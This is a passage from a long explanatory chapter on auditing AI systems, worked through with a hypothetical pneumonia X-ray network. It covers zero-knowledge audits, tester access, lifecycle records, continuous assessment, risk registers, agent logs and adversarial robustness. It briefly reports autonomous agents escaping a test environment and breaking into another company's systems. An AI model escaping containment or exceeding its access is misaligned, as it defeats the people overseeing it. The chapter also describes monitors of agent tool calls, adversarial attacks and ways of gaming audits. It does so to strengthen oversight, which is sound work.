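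Cryptographic proofs require less trust. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main tools. A *commitment* is a short code that the company computes from its weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't find different weights that fit it. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the company prove to the auditor that the network behind the code reaches a certain accuracy on a given set of images, without revealing anything else about the network. The company can later prove to a hospital that this same network produced a particular flag, which rules out the secret replacement that Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues worry about.

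The value of the proof depends on the choice of images. Luck and colleagues show that a company that knows the audit data in advance can build a model that passes with over 99% accuracy but gets less than 30% of new cases right. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, they propose that the company first commit to its network, then the auditor draw fresh images, and only then the company carry out the proof.

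They also calculate how many images this takes. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 confirmed pneumonia cases at random and passes the X-ray network if it misses at most 10% of them. A network with a true miss rate of 8% or less will then fail at most once in a thousand audits, and one with a true rate above 12% will pass at most once in a thousand. The company sees the images during the proof, so the auditor can't reuse them for the next version. With a new version every quarter, the auditor would need 40,000 fresh cases a year, which may be a bigger obstacle than the cryptography. A proof about accuracy also doesn't show a hospital whether patients consented to the use of their images.

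### What testers get and what they ask for

Most public information on access concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers usually get black-box access for days rather than weeks, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access is at the developer's discretion, and lists practical problems such as very low query limits. Some providers also update a model during the test, which can make earlier results worthless, or switch to a weaker one without notice when their servers are busy.

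Auditors may get only limited access, even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

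The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information would suit a clear jump in capabilities, and white-box access with comprehensive information would be for the largest jumps or cases where release depends on the result. Testers would also get more time, since they can't design and repeat good tests in a few days.

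The TÜV-Verband wants outside testing to stop depending on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026 the association called for independent bodies to test powerful models before they go on sale. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, its white paper with the TÜV AI.Lab, went further by calling for binding international safety rules and independent testing expertise. According to *Frontier-KI*, an article in the IT magazine *manage it* of 3 November 2026, Germany and Europe should be able to judge the risks themselves, even for models from elsewhere. Tests would take place during development, before release and in operation, and inspectors who know a particular industry would examine how it uses a model, for example in a power grid.

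These are political demands, not existing law, and here too the association has a commercial interest. The demand for tests during development would change access the most, because there is no public product to query before release and testers would have to work with unfinished models on the developer's own systems.

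## What each lifecycle phase leaves to audit

Even an auditor with full access can examine only what still exists. Auditors can produce some evidence again at any time. If the X-ray company has kept the March version of its network, they can test it on new images years later. Other evidence arises only once. If an engineer removed 4,000 blurred images in 2025 without recording it, nobody can work out in 2028 which patients were missing from the training data. For each phase, it therefore helps to ask what an auditor would want to know and what will be lost if nobody records it at the time. VDA's *AI in QM* (2026), a guide from the German car industry, also arranges its key assessment questions by process phase.

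### Planning

An auditor wants to know whether the company set the network's purpose and required performance before seeing any results. The evidence is a statement of purpose, a first list of risks, the required detection rate and notes on why the company chose one option over another. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a German whitepaper, has sections on such decision records and on a catalogue of metrics.

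The main check is to compare dates. If the 90% requirement appears in a file from January and the first test took place in March, the company set the target before testing. If the file dates from April, the 90% may only describe what the network achieved. File dates are easy to change, so a copy that a hospital received in January is better evidence. The auditor can also check whether each listed risk has a later test or measure.

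If a company writes its plan only after it has results, nobody can show that the target came before them, even if the plan is good.

### Data collection

For this phase, the auditor asks whether the 120,000 images represent the patients the network will be used on, and whether the recorded diagnoses are right. The evidence includes the hospitals' delivery lists, the scanner type and date stored with each image, and the rules for excluding images. An auditor can recount the images by hospital, trace a random sample back to the hospitals' archives, and ask two radiologists to reread a few hundred images without seeing the recorded diagnoses. Some disagreement is normal, but if the radiologists reject 8% of the diagnoses, the company can hardly claim to know the network's detection rate to within one percentage point.

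Much of this is hard to reconstruct later. If the company stored only the final diagnosis, nobody can tell whether two doctors disagreed about it. Anonymisation protects patients, but it can also permanently remove their ages, and then no auditor can check whether enough of the images are of children. The company could avoid this by saving a table of ages for each hospital before it deletes the individual details.

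Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has drafted a catalogue of checks for training data called QUAIDAL. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), which carries the agency's announcement of 1 July 2025, explains that the catalogue translates the AI Act's abstract data requirements into building blocks, measures, and finally metrics and methods. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it starts from ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and ends with 143 metrics and methods. The X-ray company might fill in the levels like this:

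| Level | Possible entry for the X-ray network |
|---|---|
| Quality criterion | Representativeness |
| Building block | Ages of the patients in the images |
| Measure | Compare these ages with those of patients at the hospitals that will use the network, and collect more images for any age group that falls short |
| Metric | Difference between the two shares for each age group, in percentage points |

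If children make up 2% of the images but 12% of the patients, the metric is 10 percentage points. To judge whether that gap is acceptable, the auditor also needs a maximum allowed gap and a good reason for using these hospitals as the comparison.

Another technique heise online mentions is deliberately weighting subgroups. Only an eighth of the company's images come from the rural hospital. If a quarter of future patients will be at rural hospitals, the company could count each rural image about 2.3 times in training. This corrects the share, but all 15,000 rural images still come from one hospital with its own scanners and doctors.

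A report by the European standards organisation ETSI defines 18 data quality metrics, with formulas, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. The metrics cover basics such as duplicates, as well as usability, fairness and privacy. A European standard on dataset quality is also in preparation, according to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

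### Training

In the training phase, an auditor checks whether the network that hospitals run came from the data and procedure the company describes. The evidence is the list of images, the code, the settings and the log of the training run. The most thorough check is to repeat the training and compare the resulting network with the one hospitals run.

An auditor who repeats a training run needs the *seed*, the number from which a random number generator produces the starting weights and the order of the images. Without the seed, the second run produces a network that may perform equally well but makes different mistakes. Processors that work in parallel can also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, even with the same seed, so the auditor has to compare outputs and allow for small differences. If the company saved intermediate versions of the network, the auditor can save time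 by repeating only the training between two of them.

If nobody recorded the seed, the auditor can't repeat the original run and has to take the company's word for much of it. According to a talk that Berghoff and colleagues summarise, the industry's own schemes for rating how well companies manage training mostly assess whether a company captures its results and models. Guidance on which results to document, and in how much detail, was still missing.

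### Evaluation

The 92% figure comes from this phase, and it is unreliable if the test images influenced the network. An auditor can recompute the figure from the stored outputs and search the training images for patients from the test set, because two X-rays of the same person taken a day apart are nearly identical.

An auditor also needs to know how many versions the company tried. Suppose it trained 40 versions that all truly detect 90% of cases, tested each on the same 1,000 cases and released the one that scored highest. If the versions' mistakes were independent, the top score would be about 92% through luck alone. The company could honestly report that score to the auditor, who would learn of the other 39 versions only if someone had kept a record of them.

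Missing records do the least lasting damage in this phase, because anyone with the network and new images can run a fresh test. But once developers have used test images to choose between versions, those images no longer count as new data. Berghoff and colleagues describe a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization that set out to develop procedures for testing medical AI on undisclosed data before any clinical evaluation.

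### Deployment and the surroundings

A good test result helps a hospital only if the hospital runs the same product under similar conditions. To check this, an auditor needs the installed version, the threshold, the settings of the software that crops and scales the images, and the instructions staff received. The auditor can also send 200 reference images through the hospital's installation and compare the scores with those the company got. A difference might mean, for example, that the hospital's archive compresses images too heavily. If updates overwrite the old settings and nobody keeps a copy, an auditor can't tell how the product was set up on the day of an accident.

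Besides the lifecycle phases, Berghoff and colleagues' Certification Readiness Matrix covers how a system is embedded in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Much of the evidence for this is in the hospital, so the auditor has to go there.

The organisation determines what happens after a flag. If no radiologist works at night, a flag at three in the morning doesn't speed anything up. An auditor can check the staffing plan and watch a shift.

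The intended use depends on a radiologist reading every image. If an overworked hospital starts leaving unflagged images until the next day, the network becomes more dangerous even though neither it nor its detection rate has changed.

The physical surroundings include the scanners, which age, and the way patients lie or stand in front of them. Developers of automated cars specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as city or motorway driving, by day or by night. The X-ray company could do the same by limiting its claims to adults and certain types of scanner. An auditor could then check whether the hospital stays within those limits.

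### Operation

Once the network is in use, an auditor wants to know whether it still works as well for current patients. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) lists evidence from operation, including logs, the weights actually loaded, inputs and outputs, error rates, incident reports and records of every change.

Comparing the network's flags with the radiologists' diagnoses can overstate its accuracy, because a radiologist who sees the flag and the coloured overlay may be swayed by them. Some of the network's false alarms would then count as correct, and the wrong diagnoses would go into the next quarter's training data. Nobody can find out afterwards what the radiologist would have concluded without the flag, so the company has to arrange an independent comparison in advance, for instance by sending a random 2% of images to a second radiologist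 who doesn't see the flags.

ETSI's specification, known as CABCA, turns the audit of a system in operation into a repeating, largely automatic process. For the X-ray network, the steps would be as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The company collects the requirements that apply to the network from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If they conflict, binding law takes precedence.
2. **Operationalisation.** It translates them into things that software can measure. Under "robustness", for example, it might list the risk that new scanners produce unfamiliar images, then define a metric for this risk, a limit, a method of measurement and how often to measure. The hospitals and other stakeholders review and approve this plan.
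3. **Evidence gathering.** Programs collect the logs and image data and calculate the metrics.
4. **Analysis.** Software compares the results with the limits.
5. **Reporting.** A report links each result to its evidence and updates the network's status to compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
6. **Follow-up.** The company corrects any fault, and the next round shows whether the correction worked.

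The last four steps repeat. A new round starts on a schedule, when the company installs a new version, or after a warning sign such as a drop in performance.

ETSI illustrates this with an invented company whose software predicts sales for an online shop. The company watches for *drift*, a growing difference between current data and the training data, and measures it with the population stability index. To calculate the index, one divides the data into categories. If a category had the share p in the training data and has the share q now, it contributes

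(q − p) × ln(q / p),

and the index is the sum over all categories. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the data are stable and a value above 0.25 means major drift. The invented company sets its limit at 0.20. When the index stays above that for three days and reaches 0.27, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data.

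The X-ray company could use scanner types as categories. Suppose 60% of the training images came from type A, 30% from type B and 10% from type C, and the current shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is then 0.30, which would trigger the alarm. The alarm wouldn't prove that the network has become worse, because it may handle type C very well. The index could also stay at zero while the network misses a new form of pneumonia, if the mix of scanners stayed the same. The company therefore needs confirmed diagnoses as well.

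Eight days of poor forecasts may leave a shop with too much stock, but eight days of missed flags in a hospital could harm patients. ETSI's example doesn't include switching the software off in the meantime, so the X-ray company and its hospitals would have to agree beforehand on when to return to the ordinary queue.

An outside auditor can follow the results through a direct data connection. A certification body could run a "living certificate", which software renews or withdraws as new evidence arrives. The provider is responsible for supplying complete and genuine evidence, and the certification body for assessing it correctly. But the provider also defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measurements. A provider that wants to look good could pick lenient limits or leave out a hospital where the system performs poorly, so the auditor should examine the plan at least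 as carefully as the results and take some measurements independently.

ETSI (2026), the announcement of the specification, calls one-off audits "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. That is convincing for a network with four versions a year, but the law doesn't say it. The specification acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require the method it sets out, but says future harmonised standards are likely to call for continuous assessment.

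### When a verdict expires

If the March version flagged 920 of 1,000 pneumonia cases at the city hospital, that will still be true in ten years. But how well a past verdict supports the conclusion that current patients get the same quality depends on what has changed since.

| Change | What an auditor has to check again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the network | Detection rate, robustness, security, coloured overlay | Records of earlier flags |
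| A supplier changes a model inside the product | Every claim about outputs that depend on this model | The origin of the company's own images |
| A new hospital starts using the product | Detection rate, false alarms and waiting times at this hospital | Results at the other hospitals |
| A hospital buys new scanners | Detection rate on images from these scanners | The list of images behind the current version |

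A full audit every quarter would be expensive. ETSI reduces the work by separating approval of the method from approval of the results. Each new version triggers a new assessment, but stakeholders have to approve the method again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. The specification doesn't define "significant", so the company and the auditor should agree on a definition in advance. They could decide, for example, that ordinary retraining on images from the same hospitals isn't significant but that adding a new type of scanner is.

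A change to a supplier's model is harder to deal with because the company may not know about it. The company can ask for advance notice in the contract and send the same reference inputs to the model every night. If the answers suddenly differ, the model has probably changed. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the company would need to repeat each input many times and compare the overall pattern of answers.

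When a new hospital starts using the network, the same network is applied to different patients. If pneumonia is rarer there, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and the front of the queue will fill up with people who could have waited. An auditor can prevent misunderstandings by stating in the verdict which version and hospitals it covers and which changes would invalidate it.

### Products with several suppliers

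The six phases suggest a single developer who goes through them in order. The X-ray company doesn't quite fit this pattern, because every quarter it turns images from operation into training data. Products built from other companies' parts fit it much less.

Suppose the X-ray company adds an assistant. A general-purpose language model from a large developer drafts the radiologist's report, a search tool finds the patient's earlier reports, and an agent from a third company books follow-up scans. The developer finished training the language model before the X-ray company thought of the assistant. If an auditor asks whether the training data suit the purpose, nobody can answer properly, because the developer didn't know the purpose and the X-ray company has never seen the data. The X-ray company can still evaluate the finished model on its own task, and must, because it can't rely on records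 from the earlier phases.

The parts can also fail together even when each one works as its supplier promised. The language model might write "no urgent findings" about a patient with a faint shadow on the lung because the case isn't an emergency, and the booking agent might then use that phrase as grounds to delay the follow-up scan by six months. Both suppliers could have excellent test results, so somebody has to test the whole chain. If the agent chooses its tools while it is running, the auditor has no fixed list of parts and needs a record of what the agent used in each case.

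For products like this, ETSI proposes a "chain of assurance". Each supplier assesses its own part and publishes the status in machine-readable form. The X-ray company's system queries this status automatically and includes it in the company's own assessment. This makes it clearer who is responsible for what, and the company would learn quickly if a status were withdrawn. But it works only if the suppliers take part, and a large developer has little reason to build a special interface for one small medical company. Assessing each part separately also wouldn't have caught the booking mistake.

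The same problems can arise within a single company. A speaker quoted by Berghoff and colleagues argued that an internal AI department should meet the same quality and documentation standards as an outside supplier. Their whitepaper also describes *federated learning*, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their data. Hospitals, for example, would each train on their own images and send back only changes to the weights. This helps privacy but leaves no central archive for an auditor to inspect. The auditor would have to visit every hospital or trust each one's description of its data.

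### From legal requirements to checks

Since companies divide the lifecycle in different ways, an auditor can also organise the work by what they examine. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, use four targets: data, model, processes and final product. They chose these broad targets partly because detailed lifecycle models vary a lot and often assume technical knowledge that lawyers and regulators don't have.

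Their mapping groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven requirements. Seven follow the principles of an earlier EU expert group, such as human oversight, transparency and fairness. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers break each requirement down into smaller ones and assign methods of checking to these. Each method is either a *control*, which looks at procedures, documents and safeguards, or a *test*, which looks at how the system behaves. Here are some that would apply to the X-ray network:

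| Requirement | What the auditor checks | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person can take control at any time | Control | Processes, final product |
| Data governance | Logs show how the company transformed its data | Control | Data, processes |
| Robustness and safety | The company monitors drift and how the system behaves under it | Test | Data, processes |
| Robustness and safety | The system's confidence scores match its actual performance | Test | Model |
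| Record-keeping | The company can reproduce earlier versions | Control | Data, model |

The mapping contains 66 methods: 53 controls and only 13 tests. For some of the tests, the auditor just checks whether testing was done. For stress testing, the auditor assesses "whether the system has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", and for attacks, whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing. An auditor could complete both by reading the company's test reports, without running the network. A company with good paperwork could therefore do well on most of the list even if its product was mediocre.

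Buscemi and colleagues are trying out the mapping with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. One check is whether engineers can override the system's decisions. The researchers don't regard their list as complete or binding, and they leave out industry-specific standards, including the one for medical device risk management. The X-ray company would have to add those and agree on a required detection rate, because the mapping calls for evidence of performance but sets no minimum level.

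## Traceability and risk management

The X-ray company's claims about traceability and risk management are the easiest to audit because, as Berghoff and colleagues noted, auditors can largely reuse methods from classical audits.

A traditional auditor picks one item, such as an invoice or a packet of medicine, and follows the paperwork back to its origin. Safety engineering uses similar records. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and standards such as IEC 61508, which applies in nuclear power and many other industries, specify which trails a manufacturer must keep, for instance from a safety requirement to the software design and on to the tests. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* noted in 2020 that AI had no such standards yet, and called for them. An auditor can follow such a trail and check that the documents exist and agree with each other without knowing how the network computes its output.

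However, companies don't always keep the records. According to Verma and colleagues, many AI developers consider documentation optional and too time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once.

### The records

The X-ray company's trail begins with *provenance*, the origin and history of each image. This includes which hospital and scanner the image came from, who made the diagnosis, and whether the hospital allowed its use for training. A dataset document describes the whole collection, including what the company left out and why. A *model card* describes a version of the network, including its purpose, test results and known limitations.

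Version control software keeps every earlier state of the code and shows who changed what. Images and weights are usually too large for it, so the company stores them elsewhere and records a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the archived images are the ones the company listed. The training configuration contains the settings, the seed, the software versions and the type of processor.

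*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that model cards describe a model at a single point in time, and that the tools developers use to log training often leave out who approved a change and why. It proposes adding entries for approvals, waivers (which allow an exception within stated limits) and attestations (which vouch for a fact, such as a dataset's licence). Each entry records the person responsible, the reason and the version concerned.

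Such logging tools are part of *MLOps*, the practice of automating how a company trains, tests and installs its models. Maturity scales for MLOps typically start with a developer who does everything by hand and end with software that retrains and installs models by itself. At a high stage, the software creates the technical records automatically, so nobody can forget to make them. But it could also install the April version without anyone deciding to, which would leave no approval to record. An auditor therefore can't treat a high maturity rating as proof that the decision log is adequate.

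Finally, the company can store its records in a hash chain to expose later edits. Each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so an edit breaks every hash from that entry on. A company that controls the whole chain could recompute them all, so it should regularly send the newest hash to an outsider, such as a hospital.

### Tracing a missed pneumonia

Suppose that in May the software doesn't flag a patient at the city hospital who turns out to have pneumonia. An auditor works backwards from the image.

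| Record | What the auditor finds | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output log | The April version gave the image 0.41, and the threshold was 0.50 | Nobody knows which version to examine, so the trace stops immediately |
| Archived weights | The previous version gives the same image 0.63 | Nobody can tell whether the fault is new |
| Version control and training configuration | Code and settings are unchanged, but the April version had 5,000 additional images | A change in the code could be to blame just as well as a change in the data |
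| Provenance | 900 of the new images have diagnoses from preliminary reports, many of which doctors later corrected | The auditor knows that the data changed but has no reason to suspect any particular images |
| Decision log | The head of development waived the usual second reading of new diagnoses to meet a deadline | Nobody can tell whether the wrong diagnoses were an oversight or a risk that somebody accepted |

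The wrong diagnoses are a plausible cause, but the trace doesn't prove it. As Ojewale and colleagues say, an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Correcting the 900 diagnoses, retraining the network and checking whether it flags the patient would test this.

### Following a result and reproducing it

One such test would prove very little, because retraining a network on the same data can change its individual predictions. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray network 50 times on the same 78,468 images, changing only the order of the images. They then ranked all test images by pneumonia score. One image ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile over the 50 runs. Across all images and 14 kinds of finding, an image's highest and lowest ranks differed by 43 percentile points on average. The network's overall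 ability to rank pneumonia images above others hardly changed.

The missed patient's score could therefore have dropped from 0.63 to 0.41 by chance, and could rise again by chance after the correction. To find out whether the wrong diagnoses mattered, the company would have to train many networks with them and many with the corrected ones, then compare the average scores.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in other medical images, including blood cells and ultrasound. The team trained groups of 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Within a group, the networks' accuracy was almost always statistically indistinguishable, but they disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of the images, depending on the type of image and network. For some patients, the result therefore depends on which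 of several equally good networks the company installed. Both teams suggest combining several networks. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, averaging the scores of ten networks reduced the variation by nearly 70%.

Even with the same seed, a training run may not repeat exactly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends up with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Processors that do many additions in parallel may do them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount can produce a very different network by the end of training.

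*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites a study in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Coakley and Gundersen also trained 186 set-ups 100 times each with different seeds. Some set-ups with good average results occasionally produced a very bad network, although this was much rarer in image classification than in forecasting. The X-ray company trains once a quarter and could get a bad network by chance, so it must test every version.

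According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a fixed seed and suitable settings are generally enough to make a run repeatable on the same hardware and software release, but not guaranteed to be enough after a change of processor or software version. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that forces different processors to calculate in the same order. However, large language models usually cost too much to train a second time.

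The auditor can trace the missed patient even if nobody can repeat the training, because recalculating the patient's score requires only the archived April weights. Conversely, a company could have a folder of images and a program that produce identical weights every time, but not know where the images came from.

### What a risk register shows

Berghoff and colleagues define risk management as identifying, analysing and prioritising risks and then using resources to make them less likely or less harmful. Companies usually keep the results in a *risk register*, a table with one row per risk. One row in the X-ray company's register might read: "Wrong diagnoses in new training images. Likelihood: medium. Harm: severe. Measure: a second radiologist rereads a sample of every batch. Responsible: head of data."

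An auditor would ask why the likelihood is only medium, request the results of the last few rereadings and talk to the head of data. Nobody carried out the measure after the waiver in April, so the auditor would also check whether anyone reassessed the risk then. If the dates show that the register hasn't changed in a year with four new versions, people probably aren't using it.

The company could pass all these checks and still have overlooked the greatest danger. Suppose engineers wrote the register and listed sixty risks, each with a measure and a responsible person. They left out the risk that a busy hospital might leave unflagged images until the next day, because this happens on the ward and not in the software. An auditor reading the register would easily spot an empty cell but would see no sign of a risk that was never listed.

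The auditor has to look outside the register to find risks missing from it, at complaints from hospitals, interviews with radiologists and accidents with similar products. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* urged developers to share such incidents, partly because they suggest questions for outsiders to ask. It also explained that developers rarely do so because the company that reports an incident risks its reputation, while everyone else shares the benefit. An auditor can therefore confirm that the company deals with the risks in its register, but not that the register is complete.

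### Whether complete records are enough

Recording everything doesn't by itself make a system auditable, because complete records can be false. If a company's form enters "second reading: done" by default, every batch will have a complete record, including batches that no second radiologist reread. A hash chain would protect these false entries as reliably as true ones. An auditor might discover the problem by comparing the entries with the second radiologist's invoices, which the company's software doesn't produce.

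Records can also be accurate but useless for checking a particular claim. Perfect provenance for all 120,000 images doesn't show how many pneumonia cases the network misses. If a hospital requires a radiologist to open every flagged image within 30 minutes, a log that records when each image was flagged but not when someone opened it can't show whether radiologists met the deadline. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an AI agent's log format lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. The company and its auditors should therefore agree on the claims before designing the log.

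Documentation for published AI models is often incomplete, and a filled-in field may contain nothing useful. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports on 97,940 models on Hugging Face. A program collected each model's documentation into a standard file and scored it for completeness from 0 to 100. The average score was 54. Training datasets appeared in 39% of the files, technical limitations in 17% and a safety risk assessment in 10%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained meaningful information.

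The score is rather generous, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every file contained, such as the file's serial number. But the program may have missed a lot. It found evaluation metrics for none of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found them in over 90% of 100 model cards from the same platform. In that smaller sample, more than 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability. Even a detailed card can mislead. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others measured in use.

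### Logs of AI agents

The X-ray network produces one number per image, so its log can be short. The booking agent in the company's assistant takes a series of actions, and Nian and colleagues argue that an audit of them has to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. If the log shows that the agent booked a follow-up scan for November but omits that it first tried June, that the booking system rejected the request, and that a nurse then approved November, the auditor may blame the agent for a delay caused by a shortage of appointments.

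*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes, and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the logs consistent across organisations. In the X-ray example, that would probably be the company, since neither the language model's developer nor the booking agent's maker sees the whole process.

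Logging every action needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it happens and writes a signed entry to a hash chain. This added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which agent made a call, but not always who passed the task to that agent.

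If the logs are lost, an auditor can sometimes recover part of the record from the agents' text. The same paper describes a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the key attributed 82% to 87% of the *tokens* (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test without agent names, the identification rate was only about 22% to 24%, compared with 4% at most for other methods. Such signals can't show whether an agent booked a scan or only wrote that it had, so they are a poor substitute for a log.

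An attacker who takes over an agent could also use it to delete the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. The paper also warns that a complete log is a privacy risk, because it may contain the whole task and any personal data the agent retrieved. For the booking agent, that would include patients' names and findings. The company can encrypt these fields, restrict who may read them and delete them after a set period, but after deletion an auditor can no longer connect a delayed scan to a patient.

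## Robustness and security

An auditor can answer most traceability questions by reading records, but determining whether the X-ray network still works with an unfamiliar scanner or withstands an attack requires testing or analysing the network itself.

*Robustness* concerns unintended variation, which can arise when a patient moves, a detector ages or a hospital buys a different scanner, while *security* concerns an adversary who deliberately changes an image, the training data or the software. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* makes the same distinction for cars. A car's AI has to recognise traffic signs that are dirty, damaged or half hidden. An attacker can also alter the image of a stop sign so that the AI mistakes it for a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

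A failure rate that hardly matters for robustness can be a serious security problem. Suppose an image classifier gives the wrong answer for one in 10,000 slightly altered versions of an image. Ordinary variation will rarely produce one of those versions, but an attacker can search for one and then use it every time.

Researchers often use "robustness" to mean both resistance to attacks and resistance to noise, blur or worn sensors. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) call the first "adversarial robustness" and the second "non-adversarial robustness". A hospital that sees an AI system described as "robust" in a brochure should ask which kind the supplier tested.

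### Tests on altered inputs

In the simplest robustness test, the auditor takes images with known diagnoses, alters them realistically and counts how many the network still gets right. The auditor could blur X-rays as if the patient had moved, darken them, tilt them by a few degrees or add the grain of an older detector.

The auditor needs a specific claim to test. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, the claim has to name the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. "The network is robust to blur" leaves most of these unspecified. An auditor could instead test the claim that "the April version still flags at least 88% of confirmed pneumonia cases when movement blurs the image by up to 2 millimetres." A pass supports little beyond that claim, because a network that works on blurred images may fail on dark ones.

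Simulated changes can also differ from real ones. A program might add the same kind of grain everywhere, while a real detector might lose a whole row of pixels. Real images from unfamiliar scanners are a better test of the company's claim about them. The auditor should use several scanners, since 10,000 images from one new scanner are still a sample of one scanner. If the network does well on five unfamiliar scanners, it will probably do well on a sixth of similar design. The five results are much weaker evidence about a new type of detector released in three years.

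A hospital also has to compare the test conditions with its own. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* tells customers that an audit report doesn't by itself mean that a service's robustness is appropriate for their application. If the auditor tested blur of up to 2 millimetres and the hospital's emergency patients often move more than that, the hospital can't rely on the pass.

### Searching for the worst case

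An auditor can search for the most damaging alteration instead of choosing alterations in advance. A common method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeatedly uses the model's weights to calculate which pixels to brighten or darken. In each round, the program changes all the pixels slightly and trims any change that exceeds an agreed limit.

An auditor can disprove a claim that no successful attack exists by finding one, but if the search finds nothing, the auditor knows only that the attacks they tried failed. A real attacker might start the search elsewhere, spend more time on it or make a kind of change the auditor never considered.

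Past defences against such attacks give good reason for caution. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and broke six completely and one partly, mostly by adapting their attacks to the defence. Several of these defences had made a successful attack harder to find without removing the weakness. Standard attacks searched in useless directions and failed, which made the network look secure.

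An auditor should therefore adapt the attack to the product. The audit report should also state the *threat model*, meaning what the auditor assumed an attacker could know and do. "Withstood PGD" means little unless the reader knows how large a change to the input the auditor allowed and how long the search ran.

### A trial audit with traffic signs

BSI and the car parts supplier ZF tried out both kinds of test in a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep. It lasted twelve months, according to B2B Cyber Security, and ended in December 2022. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues describe how the team reviewed existing safety and security standards for cars, selected what was relevant to AI and added what was missing. The resulting 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation.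 The project did not cover fairness or privacy.

The team graded each requirement by the four risk levels of the car safety standard ISO 26262. A function's level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them, so an auditor can pick the requirements that matter for a given function. Some requirements need measurements ("metric-based"), others need an examination of documents and code ("evidence-based"), and some need both.

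For the trial, the team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic sign assistant. Lane keeping and pedestrian detection matter more for safety, but the sign assistant was easier to test. The team trained a neural network on a public collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Von Twickel (2023) reports in *Towards Secure AI Systems* that the network recognised more than 99% of signs under ordinary conditions.

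One requirement reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Before an auditor can use it, someone has to decide how to measure performance, what the worst case is and how many errors to allow. The team chose an accuracy above 90% in heavy rain and used a program to add rain to 2,580 images. The network recognised 2,031 of the signs, or 78.72%, so it failed the requirement. When the team replaced the rain with a PGD attack, the network recognised only 552, or 21.40%. The network passed the requirement that training and test data be independent, because the code showed that the team had split the images into three separate sets before training.

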